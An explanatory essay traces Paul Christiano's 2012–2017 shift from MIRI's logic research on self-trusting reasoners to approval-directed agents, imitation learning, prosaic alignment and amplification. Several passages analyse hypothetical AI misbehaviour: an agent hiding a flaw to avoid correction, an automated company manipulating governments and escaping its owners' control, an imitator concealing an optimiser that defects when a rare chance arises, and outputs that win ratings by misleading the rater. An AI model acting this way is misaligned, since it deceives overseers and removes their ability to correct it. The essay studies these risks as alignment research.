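# Paul Christiano's move from MIRI-style logic research to prosaic AI alignment, 2012–2017

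## MIRI's logic research and the 2013 theorem on truth and probability

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Between 2012 and 2017 he changed his mind about how to approach it. He began by working with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, on theorems in mathematical logic about machines that reason about themselves. By 2017 he was arguing that alignment researchers should aim at systems built with ordinary machine learning, in which engineers adjust a program automatically until it does well on a large set of examples, instead of writing out its behaviour by hand.

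In 2012 Christiano was a theoretical computer scientist, soon to be at UC Berkeley. He had been posting since 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, and in his early posts he called the alignment problem "AI control". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, had also co-founded MIRI in 2000; it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The institute first hoped to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. Nobody knew what the machine would look like, so MIRI's researchers studied how an ideal agent ought to reason and decide, including about itself. This work later became known as "agent foundations".

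### Why MIRI turned to logic

MIRI's researchers expected a capable AI to rewrite its own code or build a successor, perhaps many times, and each time its goals could change in unintended ways. They therefore wanted an agent that makes a change only when it has very good reason to think the change is safe, and a proof is the best reason it can have.

An agent might act only on what it can prove in some formal system T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. If it is considering a faster successor that will also act only on proofs in T, it cannot check the successor's actions one at a time, because it cannot foresee them all. It needs a general argument that those actions will be safe, because the successor will act only when T proves the action safe and whatever T proves is true.

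In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a sufficiently strong formal system T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some sentence φ, then T already proves φ. A system that endorsed all its own proofs would have to endorse any proof of 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this strength can endorse all its own proofs. It can endorse those of a weaker system, but an agent that keeps rewriting itself would then have to move to a weaker system each time. If there were ten systems, each strong enough to prove the next one sound, an agent that started with the strongest would have no weaker system left after nine rewrites. MIRI's researchers called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

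In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved a closely related theorem about truth. Logicians give every sentence of a formal language a code number, which lets the language express claims about its own sentences. Tarski showed that no formula True(x) of such a language can hold of exactly the code numbers of its true sentences. If one did, a standard construction would yield a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", and G would be true if and only if it was not. This is the liar paradox, whose discovery the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. A system therefore has no formula for truth with which to express "everything this system proves is true" in a single sentence.

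Logicians had long known two ways around Tarski's theorem. One is to use a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe truth only for the languages below it. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. The usual objection to the second, given in *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, an online guide to the 2013 paper, is that many ordinary sentences, not just paradoxes, end up without a truth value.

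### Probabilities in place of truth values

A language cannot define truth for its own sentences, but Christiano arrived at MIRI's first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection with the idea that it might describe its own *probabilities* correctly, and that a fixed-point theorem might prove this possible. He worked on the idea for a week with Yudkowsky and with Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. Mostly they found proofs that the current version failed or that it would be no use to a self-modifying AI. A version that held up appeared only after the workshop's scheduled end. In March, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. When Christiano lectured on it at Harvard in October, MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credited him with the idea and a series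 of workshops with its development.

The paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, starts with a function P that assigns each sentence of a formal language a number from 0 to 1. Not every such function deserves to count as a probability, since one of them gives 1 to a contradiction. The authors call P *coherent* if there is some way of spreading probability over the models of the language such that P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. (A model is one complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false.) Coherence comes down to a few rules:

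- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.
- Tautologies get 1 and contradictions get 0.
- Logically equivalent sentences get the same number.

The draft did not list the rule about equivalent sentences, and several readers concluded in the discussion under the *Walkthrough* that the proof needs it.

These rules suffice because a random procedure can use P to build a complete and consistent theory that contains each sentence φ with probability exactly P(φ). The procedure goes through all the sentences in order. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence φ open, it adds φ with probability P(φ given the choices so far) and adds "not φ" otherwise.

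Next the authors add a symbol to the language, here written Pr, which is meant to stand for P itself. Coherence alone does not make P right about Pr. A coherent P could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(φ) is not 1". The obvious cure is to demand, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

> a < P(φ) < b **if and only if** P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1

No coherent P meets this demand, by a version of the liar paradox. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the demand requires P to assign probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1". Since that sentence is equivalent to G, P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If instead P(G) = 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1", and the converse of the demand implies that P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

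So the authors keep one direction only. Their **reflection principle** is:

> if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1

Surprisingly little is lost. If P assigns positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. Otherwise, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) lying in some small interval around P(φ) that doesn't overlap the range from a to b. The two directions now differ only at the endpoints.

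The theorem is that for any consistent theory T in the original language, there is a coherent P that gives probability 1 to everything in T and obeys the reflection principle for every sentence of the enlarged language, including sentences that contain Pr. The theorem would be trivial if it covered only sentences without Pr. The first draft mistakenly stated that weaker version until a reader caught the error, although the proof already covered the stronger one.

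#### A liar with a probability

For a rational number p between 0 and 1, let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < p", the claim that G's own probability is below p.

If P(G) were higher than p, the reflection principle would require P to assign probability 1 to Pr(G) > p. That contradicts G, so P(G) would have to be 0, which is not higher than p. If P(G) were lower than p, P would have to assign probability 1 to Pr(G) < p. That statement is G, so P(G) would be 1, which is not lower than p. Therefore P(G) must equal p.

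The argument fails when P assigns G a probability of exactly p, so the system avoids contradiction. Suppose p = 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) lying between 0.299 and 0.301, and to it lying in any narrower interval around 0.3 with rational endpoints. But the reflection principle doesn't determine which side of 0.3 it falls on. P assigns 30% to Pr(G) being just below 0.3 and 70% to it being exactly 0.3 or just above. Since G is true only if Pr(G) is below 0.3, 30% is the right probability for G.

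Cases like this can arise outside logic. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her confidence that she will get the promotion is below one half, and Alice cannot fake her confidence level. If she knows this and reasons as the theorem prescribes, her confidence will be exactly one half.

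#### How the proof works

The proof resembles John Nash's proof that equilibria exist in games. Both use Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, though the proof here uses a version for infinitely many dimensions.

Let A be the set of all coherent functions on the enlarged language that give T probability 1. The full description of a function Q in A consists of the sentences "a < Pr(φ) < b" for every φ and every rational interval (a, b) that contains Q(φ). Let f(Q) be the set of functions in A that assign probability 1 to every sentence in that description. A function P satisfies the reflection principle if it belongs to f(P), because it then assigns probability 1 to every sentence in its own description.

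Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a P if a few conditions hold. The set A must be non-empty, convex and compact. It is non-empty because T has a model, convex because a mixture of two coherent functions is coherent, and compact because a limit of coherent functions is coherent. Each f(Q) must also be non-empty and convex. It is non-empty because one can take a model of T and interpret Pr as Q, and convex because if two functions assign probability 1 to a sentence, so does their average.

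The remaining condition is a kind of continuity. If functions Qₙ converge to Q, and functions Pₙ, each chosen from f(Qₙ), converge to P, then P must belong to f(Q). Suppose Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b. Then Qₙ(φ) does too for all large enough n, so each of those Pₙ assigns probability 1 to "a < Pr(φ) < b", and so does their limit P. This step works only for strict inequalities. If Q(φ) were exactly 0.3 while every Qₙ(φ) was slightly off, no Pₙ would have to assign probability 1 to "Pr(φ) = 0.3". The proof therefore depends on the slight imprecision in the reflection principle. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" ends by calling Tarski's result in some sense "an artifact of the infinite precision" needed to talk about complete certainty.

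### Limits of the result

The blur itself bothered Christiano very little. He compared it to programming, where he would never rely on two floating-point numbers being exactly equal.

A less visible problem arises with sentences about infinitely many cases. In the liar example with p = 0.3, if T is ordinary set theory and probabilities are ordinary real numbers, then any Pr(G) below 0.3 falls short by more than 1/n for some whole number n. P gives 30% probability to Pr(G) being below 0.3, and so to the existence of such an n. Yet for each particular n, P gives probability 0 to the claim that Pr(G) falls short by more than 1/n. One could rule this out by requiring the probability that some n has a property to be the limit, as k grows, of the probability that one of the first k numbers has it. But Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that a probability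 function with that feature must coincide with truth about the whole numbers, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines such a function.

Kakutani's theorem establishes that a suitable P exists but does not provide a way to compute it. Mercier and colleagues do not discuss the 2013 paper, but a theorem of theirs implies that no other proof could provide one either. They show that no computable function can both give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and add the probabilities of incompatible sentences in the normal way. If such a function existed, a program could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic and keep either φ or "not φ" for each, making sure that its choices so far had positive probability together. This would produce a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out any program that does so.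 Every P in the 2013 theorem has both properties as long as T includes arithmetic, so none of them is computable.

At best, this approach can yield a function that is computable "in the limit", meaning that a program makes an endless series of guesses that converge on the right number but never indicates how close it has come. Mercier and colleagues construct such functions (without the reflection principle) and find them "wholly unsatisfying" for a reasoner with finite time.

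The most awkward limit for MIRI's purposes is that P obeys the reflection principle but cannot be certain that it does, as the *Walkthrough* reports. The liar sentence with p = 1 shows why. This sentence, G, is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1", and by the earlier argument P(G) = 1. Suppose P were also certain of the reflection principle, stated for Pr in general, and of the basic rules of probability. P could then reason that if Pr(G) were below 1, the principle would give "Pr(G) < 1" probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) would also be 1, a contradiction. Hence Pr(G) is 1 and G is false. P would be certain of this conclusion, so P(G) would be 0, which contradicts P(G) = 1. The authors left open whether some weaker principle could be strong enough to be interesting and still safe for P to assert.

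The theorem did not solve the self-trust problem, and Christiano and his coauthors did not say it had. They still needed a version that a machine could compute and a worked example of an agent using it to approve a successor. Trusting a successor that reasons the same way also looks a lot like being certain of one's own reflection principle, and P cannot assign probability 1 to its own.

Readers who tried to build a decision-maker on the reflection principle found another problem. Suppose G is the liar sentence with p = 0.1, and an agent must choose between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. G has probability 0.1, so the gamble is worth 9. But if the agent is already certain that it will take the 5, then to value the gamble it must work out what would happen if it took an action to which it assigns probability zero, and the principle doesn't constrain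 the answer. The agent may conclude that G would be true if it gambled, in which case it takes the 5, just as it was certain it would.

### Later work and later judgements

Philosophers of probability have since met the same obstacles. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) set out a deliberately minimal theory of a probability that applies to sentences about itself. It consists mainly of the usual rules for finite sums and a rule that whatever the theory proves has probability 1. Even this theory becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that whatever has probability 1 has probability 1 of having probability 1. It also becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that φ has probability a, given that its probability is a, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had thought uncontroversial. The theory is consistent with one introspective axiom,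 which states that if it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain.

Cieśliński and colleagues add that a particular probability function might still *satisfy* the first of these axioms. The contradiction arises only if the principle is an axiom, because only then does the theory give it probability 1. In 2013, Christiano and his coauthors found the same gap between obeying a principle and asserting it. When Cieśliński and colleagues extend their theory to infinite sums, it stays consistent but proves that some number has a property while also proving that 0, 1, 2 and every other number each lack it. They consider this nearly as bad as a contradiction. A similar defect led the philosopher Hartry Field to drop a theory of truth with infinitely many truth values, a decision that the online essay *Infinitesimally False* calls too hasty.

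Campbell-Moore calls the 2013 result interesting but prefers a different solution. She proposes stating the introspection principle with the word "true" in it and leaving the paradoxes to a theory of truth that already handles them. This also has drawbacks, since one of her constructions gives sentences intervals instead of single probabilities, and "the liar is true or it is not" no longer has probability 1.

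MIRI's successor to the theorem came in 2016, when Christiano was already working on other things. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) replaced a single perfect P with probabilities that improve day by day. They treat the probabilities as market prices for bets on sentences, and require that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Some computable procedure meets this standard. The probabilities it assigns to liar sentences about their own probability on day n converge on p, the value required by the 2013 theorem.

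It also has a form of self-trust. Ideally, if the reasoner learns that it will later give φ more than probability p, it should give φ at least p now. This runs into a familiar problem with a liar sentence about the later probability, because a reasoner that learns the later value is above p knows that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by giving the reasoner only a slightly blurred reading of its later probabilities, much as the 2013 paper blurred Pr. They acknowledge that the procedure uses its resources inefficiently, that its guarantees hold only in the long run, and that it does not make decisions. The work is progress since 2013 on how an agent could approve its own successor, but it does not provide a usable method.

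Christiano also wrote a 2014 MIRI technical report, "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics", about reasoners that do not know all the consequences of what they believe. A coherent P, by contrast, has to assign every provable fact about the digits of π the same probability as 1 + 1 = 2. He also co-wrote a 2014 paper on "program equilibrium", about programs that read each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. If each program cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will, then Löb's theorem, the obstacle in the self-trust problem, guarantees that they both cooperate.

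Opinions of the theorem still differ. The mathematician John Baez wrote about it at length soon after the draft appeared, and in 2026 some alignment researchers still ranked it with the program-equilibrium result among the best work in agent foundations. Sceptics doubt that intelligence is simple enough for theories as clean as those of physics, and suspect that any such theory will leave out whatever matters in a real machine. Defenders usually reply that physics did not look simple before Newton either. The theorem has held up well as mathematics, and the work leading from it to the 2016 market procedure was cumulative progress. The sceptics' point is harder to dismiss for the research's original purpose, because after all this work nobody had an agent that could use any of it.

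## Why Christiano first dismissed imitation learning, and what replaced that view

Imitation learning trains a system to do what a human demonstrator would do. Engineers collect examples of human work, such as sentences with their translations, and adjust the system until its output matches. In reinforcement learning, the system acts without being shown the right answer, receives a numerical reward from time to time, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Christiano's first detailed proposal for giving an AI a goal used neither method. He published it in April 2012, a year before the theorem on truth and probability.

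### A goal defined by a simulated human

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity" for a way around the difficulty of writing down what is good. Instead of listing good outcomes, one describes a process that would work out what is good and has the machine follow its verdict. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this precise enough to write as a program. His construction has these parts:

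- **H** is a mathematical description of one particular person's brain. Given enough brain-imaging data, H is the model that an exhaustive search would find to explain the data.
- **T** is an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. H sits at its terminal and can run any program at all.
- **U** is the number that H, or whatever H has built by then, finally outputs. The AI's only goal is to make U as high as possible.

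Christiano brought the idea to LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. In the discussion there, he expected H to first create a very pleasant environment to work in, and then a community of colleagues, perhaps copies of H or people reconstructed from simulated worlds. They could take as long as they liked to decide what should be done. They could also simulate the AI, watch it reason, and output a high number only if they approved of its behaviour, so the number could depend on what a real machine does even though it is computed in an imaginary world.

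Running this program would take far too long, so the AI instead reasons about the program's output, much as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation too long to carry out. If people can guess that H would give a low number to an AI that tortures humans, an equally clever AI should be able to guess it too.

This construction doesn't require machine learning. An exhaustive search defines H, a little mathematics defines T, and the AI receives its goal as a definition, without examples or rewards. The construction assumes that someone can build a powerful reasoner that will accept any mathematically defined goal, which is close to the kind of agent MIRI's researchers had in mind. There is no obvious place in a neural network to insert such a definition. Training shapes the network's behaviour through examples or rewards, and nobody can supply examples of the correct value of U.

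Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal to be "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a catastrophe. He did not think he had solved the alignment problem. One LessWrong reader compared the plan to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the problem. Others expected H to go mad, to procrastinate forever in a world made for its own pleasure, or to decide that the simulated people mattered more than the biological ones. Another pointed out that the AI would start with no grasp of human values and might do terrible damage before it worked out that U ruled it out.

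The most telling objection was that the AI might be unable to work out what the definition implied. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. An exhaustive search could still recover the data in principle, so U would be exactly the same number. But an AI unable to carry out that search could never get from the definition to the conclusion that torture is bad. The reader who raised this objection doubted that the AI would do much better with the raw data. Christiano hoped it would realise that it could learn about H by watching people or asking them. About ten years later, he described the same problem as his basic concern with the 2012 construction, saying that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about so abstract a definition.

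### What he remembered and what he wrote

When readers questioned him online in 2021, Christiano said he had regretted it almost every time he avoided a solution because it felt like cheating. Often the solution really didn't count, he said, but it was important to know exactly why. The most important case was "dismissing imitation learning back in 2012-2014", along with more or less giving up on machine learning altogether. He recognised the mistake only while writing a more careful explanation of why he thought those approaches were doomed.

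That recollection came at least seven years after the events, and his posts from the time support one half of it better than the other. He did dismiss imitation. *The steering problem*, from around 2014, asks whether someone who could use human-level cognitive abilities, without seeing how they worked inside, could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. Its example is an AI running an academic conference. The AI's designers could try to specify what makes a conference good, but the requirements are too varied. They could have it maximise attendees' satisfaction, but a superficial survey would produce a conference optimised for superficial measures, and a thorough one would cost too much. They could also have it imitate successful organisers. Christiano rejected this option in two sentences, arguing that a copy "can never do any better than the humans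 we are imitating" and would probably do worse unless someone told it which parts of their behaviour mattered and why.

The same post is harder to reconcile with "giving up on machine learning". Christiano included a program that learns from labelled examples and a reinforcement learner among the abilities a designer might have. He also discussed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from how they behave, as a possible way to specify goals. He treated the learners as idealised components with guaranteed performance rather than studying real ones. Still, his description fits the 2012 construction much better than it fits his work two years later.

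By then he also had doubts about working only on narrow, precise questions. When he announced *The steering problem* on LessWrong, he gave as one example the question of what kind of reasoning process trusts itself, which was the problem behind MIRI's logic research. He accepted that precision helps progress, but warned that when people narrow the problem too far, most of the work is in choosing the narrower problem, and so are most of the chances to go wrong.

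### The case against imitation

The main argument against imitation in the conference example is that a copy is no more capable than the person copied. This is true of one copy working at human speed. But the standard in *The steering problem* was that a program be as useful as a particular human, whom Christiano called Hugh. A program meets this standard if any project that relies on Hugh could use the program instead without much extra cost, delay or side effects. A perfect copy of Hugh would easily meet it, and a project could run as many copies as it could afford.

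Christiano also wanted methods that would scale far past human abilities, and copying Hugh is not enough for that. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway* he noted that imitation would need some form of bootstrapping to produce very sophisticated behaviour. His later proposal, amplification, was one way to bootstrap. Each new AI learns from a human who works with many copies of the previous one.

A different worry is that some human behaviour is too hard to copy. Suppose a robot tries to imitate a chef but cannot match the chef's knife work. Moving the knife in *almost* the same way may be much worse than chopping slowly and clumsily in its own way. Christiano observed in *Against mimicry* that the outcome depends on how the system approximates behaviour it cannot reproduce.

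The obvious fallback is maximisation. The robot could infer the chef's goal and pursue it, or choose the movements that a rater would score as the best reproduction of the chef's. Christiano thought this was sensible, and the only response anyone really understood. But he was interested in imitation partly because it might avoid the problems of maximisation, so he thought it was also worth trying to "fix" direct imitation.

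One possible fix is for the human to act in ways the machine can copy. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a program called Eva learns to tell Hugh's behaviour from the machine's, while the machine learns to make this difficult. Hugh can help by inspecting what Eva has learned and adapting his behaviour until Eva can no longer tell the two apart. In the chef example, the chef would switch to cuts the robot can make. Christiano thought something similar already happened without planning, because researchers concentrate on tasks their systems can manage, using methods their systems can copy.

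The remaining fear was that an imitator's errors could be harmful. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, although researchers seldom described it that way. Object-recognition systems copy the people who label images, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He argued that the difficulty with scaling up such systems was that they might stop working, not that they would become dangerous. Engineers would then replace them or add something else. This argument is less reassuring about whatever replaces imitation, which might well be reinforcement learning, where engineers already struggled to define rewards that produce the behaviour they want.

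How much error is acceptable also depends on what the system is for. *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano's status report on his proposed solutions, lists the "nice" assumptions behind them. They required either that the learner's errors be very small or come mostly at the start, or that there be no small set of "make or break" decisions. An error rate of one in a thousand is excellent for a translator but not for a controller making decisions at a nuclear plant. Operators can't count on other AIs to catch the error, because many of them may fail at the same time.

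### Approval-directed agents

Christiano proposed his main alternative to giving an AI a goal in a 2014 post, "Approval-directed agents". An **approval-directed agent** has a human overseer, again called Hugh. The agent estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

A goal-directed agent scores the *results* of its actions. It picks the action with the highest expected U(w), where U(w) is the value of a world w. An approval-directed agent scores the action a itself, using U′(a). In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano left open whether maximising U′(a) would always be a satisfactory substitute, because maximising U(w) might be a very useful principle for organising a complex system.

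#### An invented example with numbers

Suppose an AI is choosing among three plans for Hugh's conference. The attendees will score the conference from 0 to 10, and Hugh would rate each plan from 0 to 100 after thinking it over.

| Plan | Expected attendee score | Hugh's expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| A solid, ordinary programme | 7.5 | 80 |
| Secret gifts for attendees who give full marks | 9.4 | 10 |
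| An unfamiliar format that would work well | 8.5 | 55 |

The 9.4 is a weighted average of two outcomes: a 95% chance that the gifts stay secret, with a score of 9.8, and a 5% chance that they are discovered, with a score of 1.8. The AI is also unsure what Hugh would think of the gifts. It gives a 90% chance to a rating of 5 and a 10% chance to a rating of 55, for an average of 10.

A goal-directed agent that maximises the attendee score chooses the gifts. If Hugh had thought to forbid gifts, it would look for another trick. The approval-directed agent chooses the ordinary programme without anyone having to anticipate the bribery. But it also rejects the unfamiliar format, which would have been better, because Hugh could not see that it would work.

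The two agents also differ when Hugh wants to correct them. A goal-directed agent whose goal is almost right has a motive to hide the mistake, as Christiano noted in *The steering problem*, because a correction would stop it from achieving its current goal. An approval-directed agent chooses actions by how highly Hugh would rate them, and he would presumably rate hiding a mistake close to zero.

Like the 2012 construction, this one defines good behaviour by what a human would conclude after long thought. In 2012 that human, H, lived in an imaginary world and had to decide what the whole future should be like. Hugh is a real person who judges one action at a time, so engineers can ask him to rate some actions and train a program to predict his answers. His ratings after long reflection remain partly hypothetical, but the gap between those and the ratings engineers can collect is much smaller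 than it was in 2012.

Christiano had become much more optimistic by the time of his status report, where he wrote that the problem overall seemed "much easier than I anticipated". He had a candidate solution for a system that could answer any precise question as well as a human, but it was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For reinforcement learners and systems that learn from labelled examples, he had a "superficially plausible" approach but little idea whether it would work. If it did, it would carry over to essentially any other reasonable kind of AI.

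Christiano acknowledged a weakness in all these methods. They treat human judgment as a black box, so a judgment counts as a mistake only if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation. An AI might in some sense "know" that Hugh was wrong without this affecting its behavior. The alternative would be to study *why* Hugh made a judgment and identify the errors in his reasoning, but Christiano couldn't see how to do this even with a perfect model of a person and unlimited time to think.

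In 2021 Christiano said that "Approval-directed agents" was probably his favourite of his own blog posts, given how confused he had been when he started. He said it had put him in a much better direction for thinking about AI safety, although he had not yet understood where the difficulties lay.

### Approval, imitation and which is safer

Approval-direction can differ from imitating a faster human because people can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had. Hugh may therefore give his highest rating to something he could not have demonstrated. In the ideal case the two may still come close, since the action Hugh would rate highest after long thought may be the one he would take himself if he had the time.

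In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano also thought that human ratings suited weak reasoners and imitation suited very powerful ones. A weak system can learn from a low rating long before it can reproduce an expert's work, and it is unlikely to fool the person rating it. A very powerful system can copy a human successfully, but if trained on ratings it may find actions that look good to the rater and are not. He wanted to combine the methods because he expected practical AI systems to be very powerful in some respects and worse than humans in others.

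Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that a powerful imitator is probably safe. No human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a system that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitation learner will imitate humans well.

Cohen then tries to rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion, one of which comes from Christiano's own writing in 2016. Most of them involve a process inside the imitator that has its own aims and takes control of the imitator's behaviour. In Christiano's version, an ideal predictor considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs describe whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might predict the data correctly for a while to gain influence over what the predictor does later. This is a serious problem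 for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, but it is much less clear that anything like it would happen in a neural network of realistic size.

Cohen finds all these stories implausible. His simple argument is strong for an imitator that is accurate everywhere, but training mostly tests accuracy in ordinary situations. A process that copies people perfectly until one rare opportunity arises would score as well in training as an honest copy. Training neither favours such a process nor protects against it. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 online discussion, had already raised the concerns that small deviations from perfect imitation might matter for safety and that humans may not be safe in extreme circumstances. A faithful copy of a decent person could still behave badly if it suddenly had enormous power. The commenter still thought the approach was definitely worth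 investigating.

In a later comment, Christiano asked whether superhuman behaviour or a hidden optimiser with the wrong aims would come first as imitators improve. Such an optimiser might imitate people because doing so serves its own plans, whereas another system might pursue goals only because the people it imitates do. Existing language models looked to him much more like the second kind, since the easiest way to make them optimise for something was to have them imitate a human who was optimising for it.

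This also gives imitation an advantage over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that Christiano later helped make practical at the AI company OpenAI. The method trains a system to produce outputs that people rate highly, so it closely resembles approval-direction. If an output earns a high rating by misleading the rater, training makes similar outputs more likely. Imitation learning does not reward a system for being more persuasive than the people it copies.

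## The case for aligning AI built with known methods, and the objections to it

Imitation and approval-direction both assume a machine that learns from people. In his November 2016 blog post "Prosaic AI Alignment", Christiano explained why researchers should focus on such machines. He used **prosaic AGI** (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI that can match human behaviour in general but that engineers build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. They might, for example, take the deep learning of 2016, which trains large neural networks, and add computing power, data and a good deal of tinkering. "Prosaic AI alignment" means aligning this kind of AI by any method that works, including exotic mathematics.

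### The argument

Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that someone would build prosaic AGI. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and learning algorithms with plenty of data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. He guessed that someone forced in 1990 to describe how AGI might work could have given a 10–20% chance to much the same methods.

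If prosaic AGI arrived, nobody would know how to align it. Its builders would most likely use reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as a game score or profit. Christiano imagined an automated company trained to maximise its profit. It might sell cheaper widgets than human firms, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals. The shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and reward, but a much more capable company might escape that control. Developers could agree to keep such systems weak, but anyone who cheated would gain an advantage. Christiano thought humanity would probably cope, but he saw a significant risk that it would not.

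Christiano doubted that building prosaic AGI would make the solution to alignment clear, because prosaic AGI by definition comes without deep new insight. Its builders would learn which network designs and training tricks work, and they would have a real system to experiment on, which might make alignment research several times more efficient. But in 2016 nobody knew what code to write for the existing alignment proposals, or even which experiments to run, so the lack of such details was not the obstacle.

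Researchers could therefore start at once by writing down a program that might become a superhuman reinforcement learner with enough computing power, then looking for a way to align it. Even if AGI needed some new idea, it would probably share many techniques with this program, so part of the work would carry over.

Some researchers at MIRI believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that nobody could be confident of this, because it is a claim about every possible solution, much as "nobody can break into this computer" is a claim about every possible attack. He added that if it was true, strong evidence for it would be extremely valuable, because people would then know that they could not catch up on alignment after AGI arrived and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe.

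### From possible to priority

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. A 10% chance of prosaic AGI does not justify that by itself. He added that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if AI came within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, and that prosaic AGI seemed much more likely in that case than if AI came later. In a rough calculation, a 10% possibility that counts tenfold has a weight of 1.0, against 0.9 for everything else. This overstates the case, since it treats all prosaic AGI as early and all other AGI as late, and the factor of ten was a rough guess. It also assumes that, timing aside, an hour of work does as much good for prosaic AGI as for other kinds, which MIRI's researchers denied.

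Christiano had also claimed that even if each form of prosaic AGI needed its own alignment method, knowing the right form in advance would speed up the work by at most 1 divided by the probability of the *most* likely form. A reader in the comments thought the limit should use the probability of the *least* likely form. Suppose there are four possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and researchers divide their effort in the same proportions. If the 5% design comes about, only a twentieth of their work will have been useful, and knowing the design in advance would have made them twenty times as effective.

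Christiano replied that he meant the first unit of effort, which would go to the 50% design. That effort has an even chance of being useful, so knowing the design in advance would only double its expected value. The reader accepted this for one person but pointed out that a group would spread its work to reduce the risk of having nothing. Even then the average loss is modest. With the proportions above, 36.5% of the group's work would be useful on average, so knowing the design in advance would make the group a little less than three times as effective. Uncertainty about the details is therefore a poor reason to wait. But a field that spreads its work would also keep some people on MIRI-style theory, and Christiano's numbers are not an argument against doing so.

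### One round of amplification

Christiano's main proposal for aligning a prosaic AI was **amplification**, which he developed under the names ALBA and "iterated distillation and amplification". It addresses a weakness of approval-directed agents, whose overseer may not understand what a more capable AI is doing. Suppose A₀ is a weak assistant that can answer simple questions about as a person would, and Hugh is again the human overseer. One round goes like this:

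1. Hugh takes a question that is too hard for A₀, such as whether a town should replace its bridge. He splits it into smaller questions about repair costs, traffic and so on, and gives each to a copy of A₀.
2. He reads the answers, asks follow-up questions and writes an overall answer. He and the copies do this for many different questions.
3. Engineers train a new system, A₁, to do directly what the whole team does. It can learn by imitating the team's answers or from the team's ratings of its own.
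4. Hugh starts again with copies of A₁ in place of A₀.

If training lost nothing and every question had ten parts, one answer from A₃ would be equivalent to about a thousand answers from A₀. Hugh can be thorough because he checks only a small fraction of the AI's decisions. He might spend a day on a decision that the AI makes in a second.

The hope is that alignment survives each round. If Hugh and A₀ are both trying to help, their team should be too, and if training preserves this, so is A₁. The overseeing team is always at least slightly more capable than the system it trains. Alignment could still fail if the team's combined work goes wrong in a way that none of its members intends, or if training produces a system with some other aim.

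### Learning a goal from human comparisons

Christiano finished his PhD in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where, according to Filan (2021), he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. In June 2017, he and collaborators at OpenAI and DeepMind published a simpler experiment that did not use amplification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a neural network could learn a goal from a practical number of human judgements.

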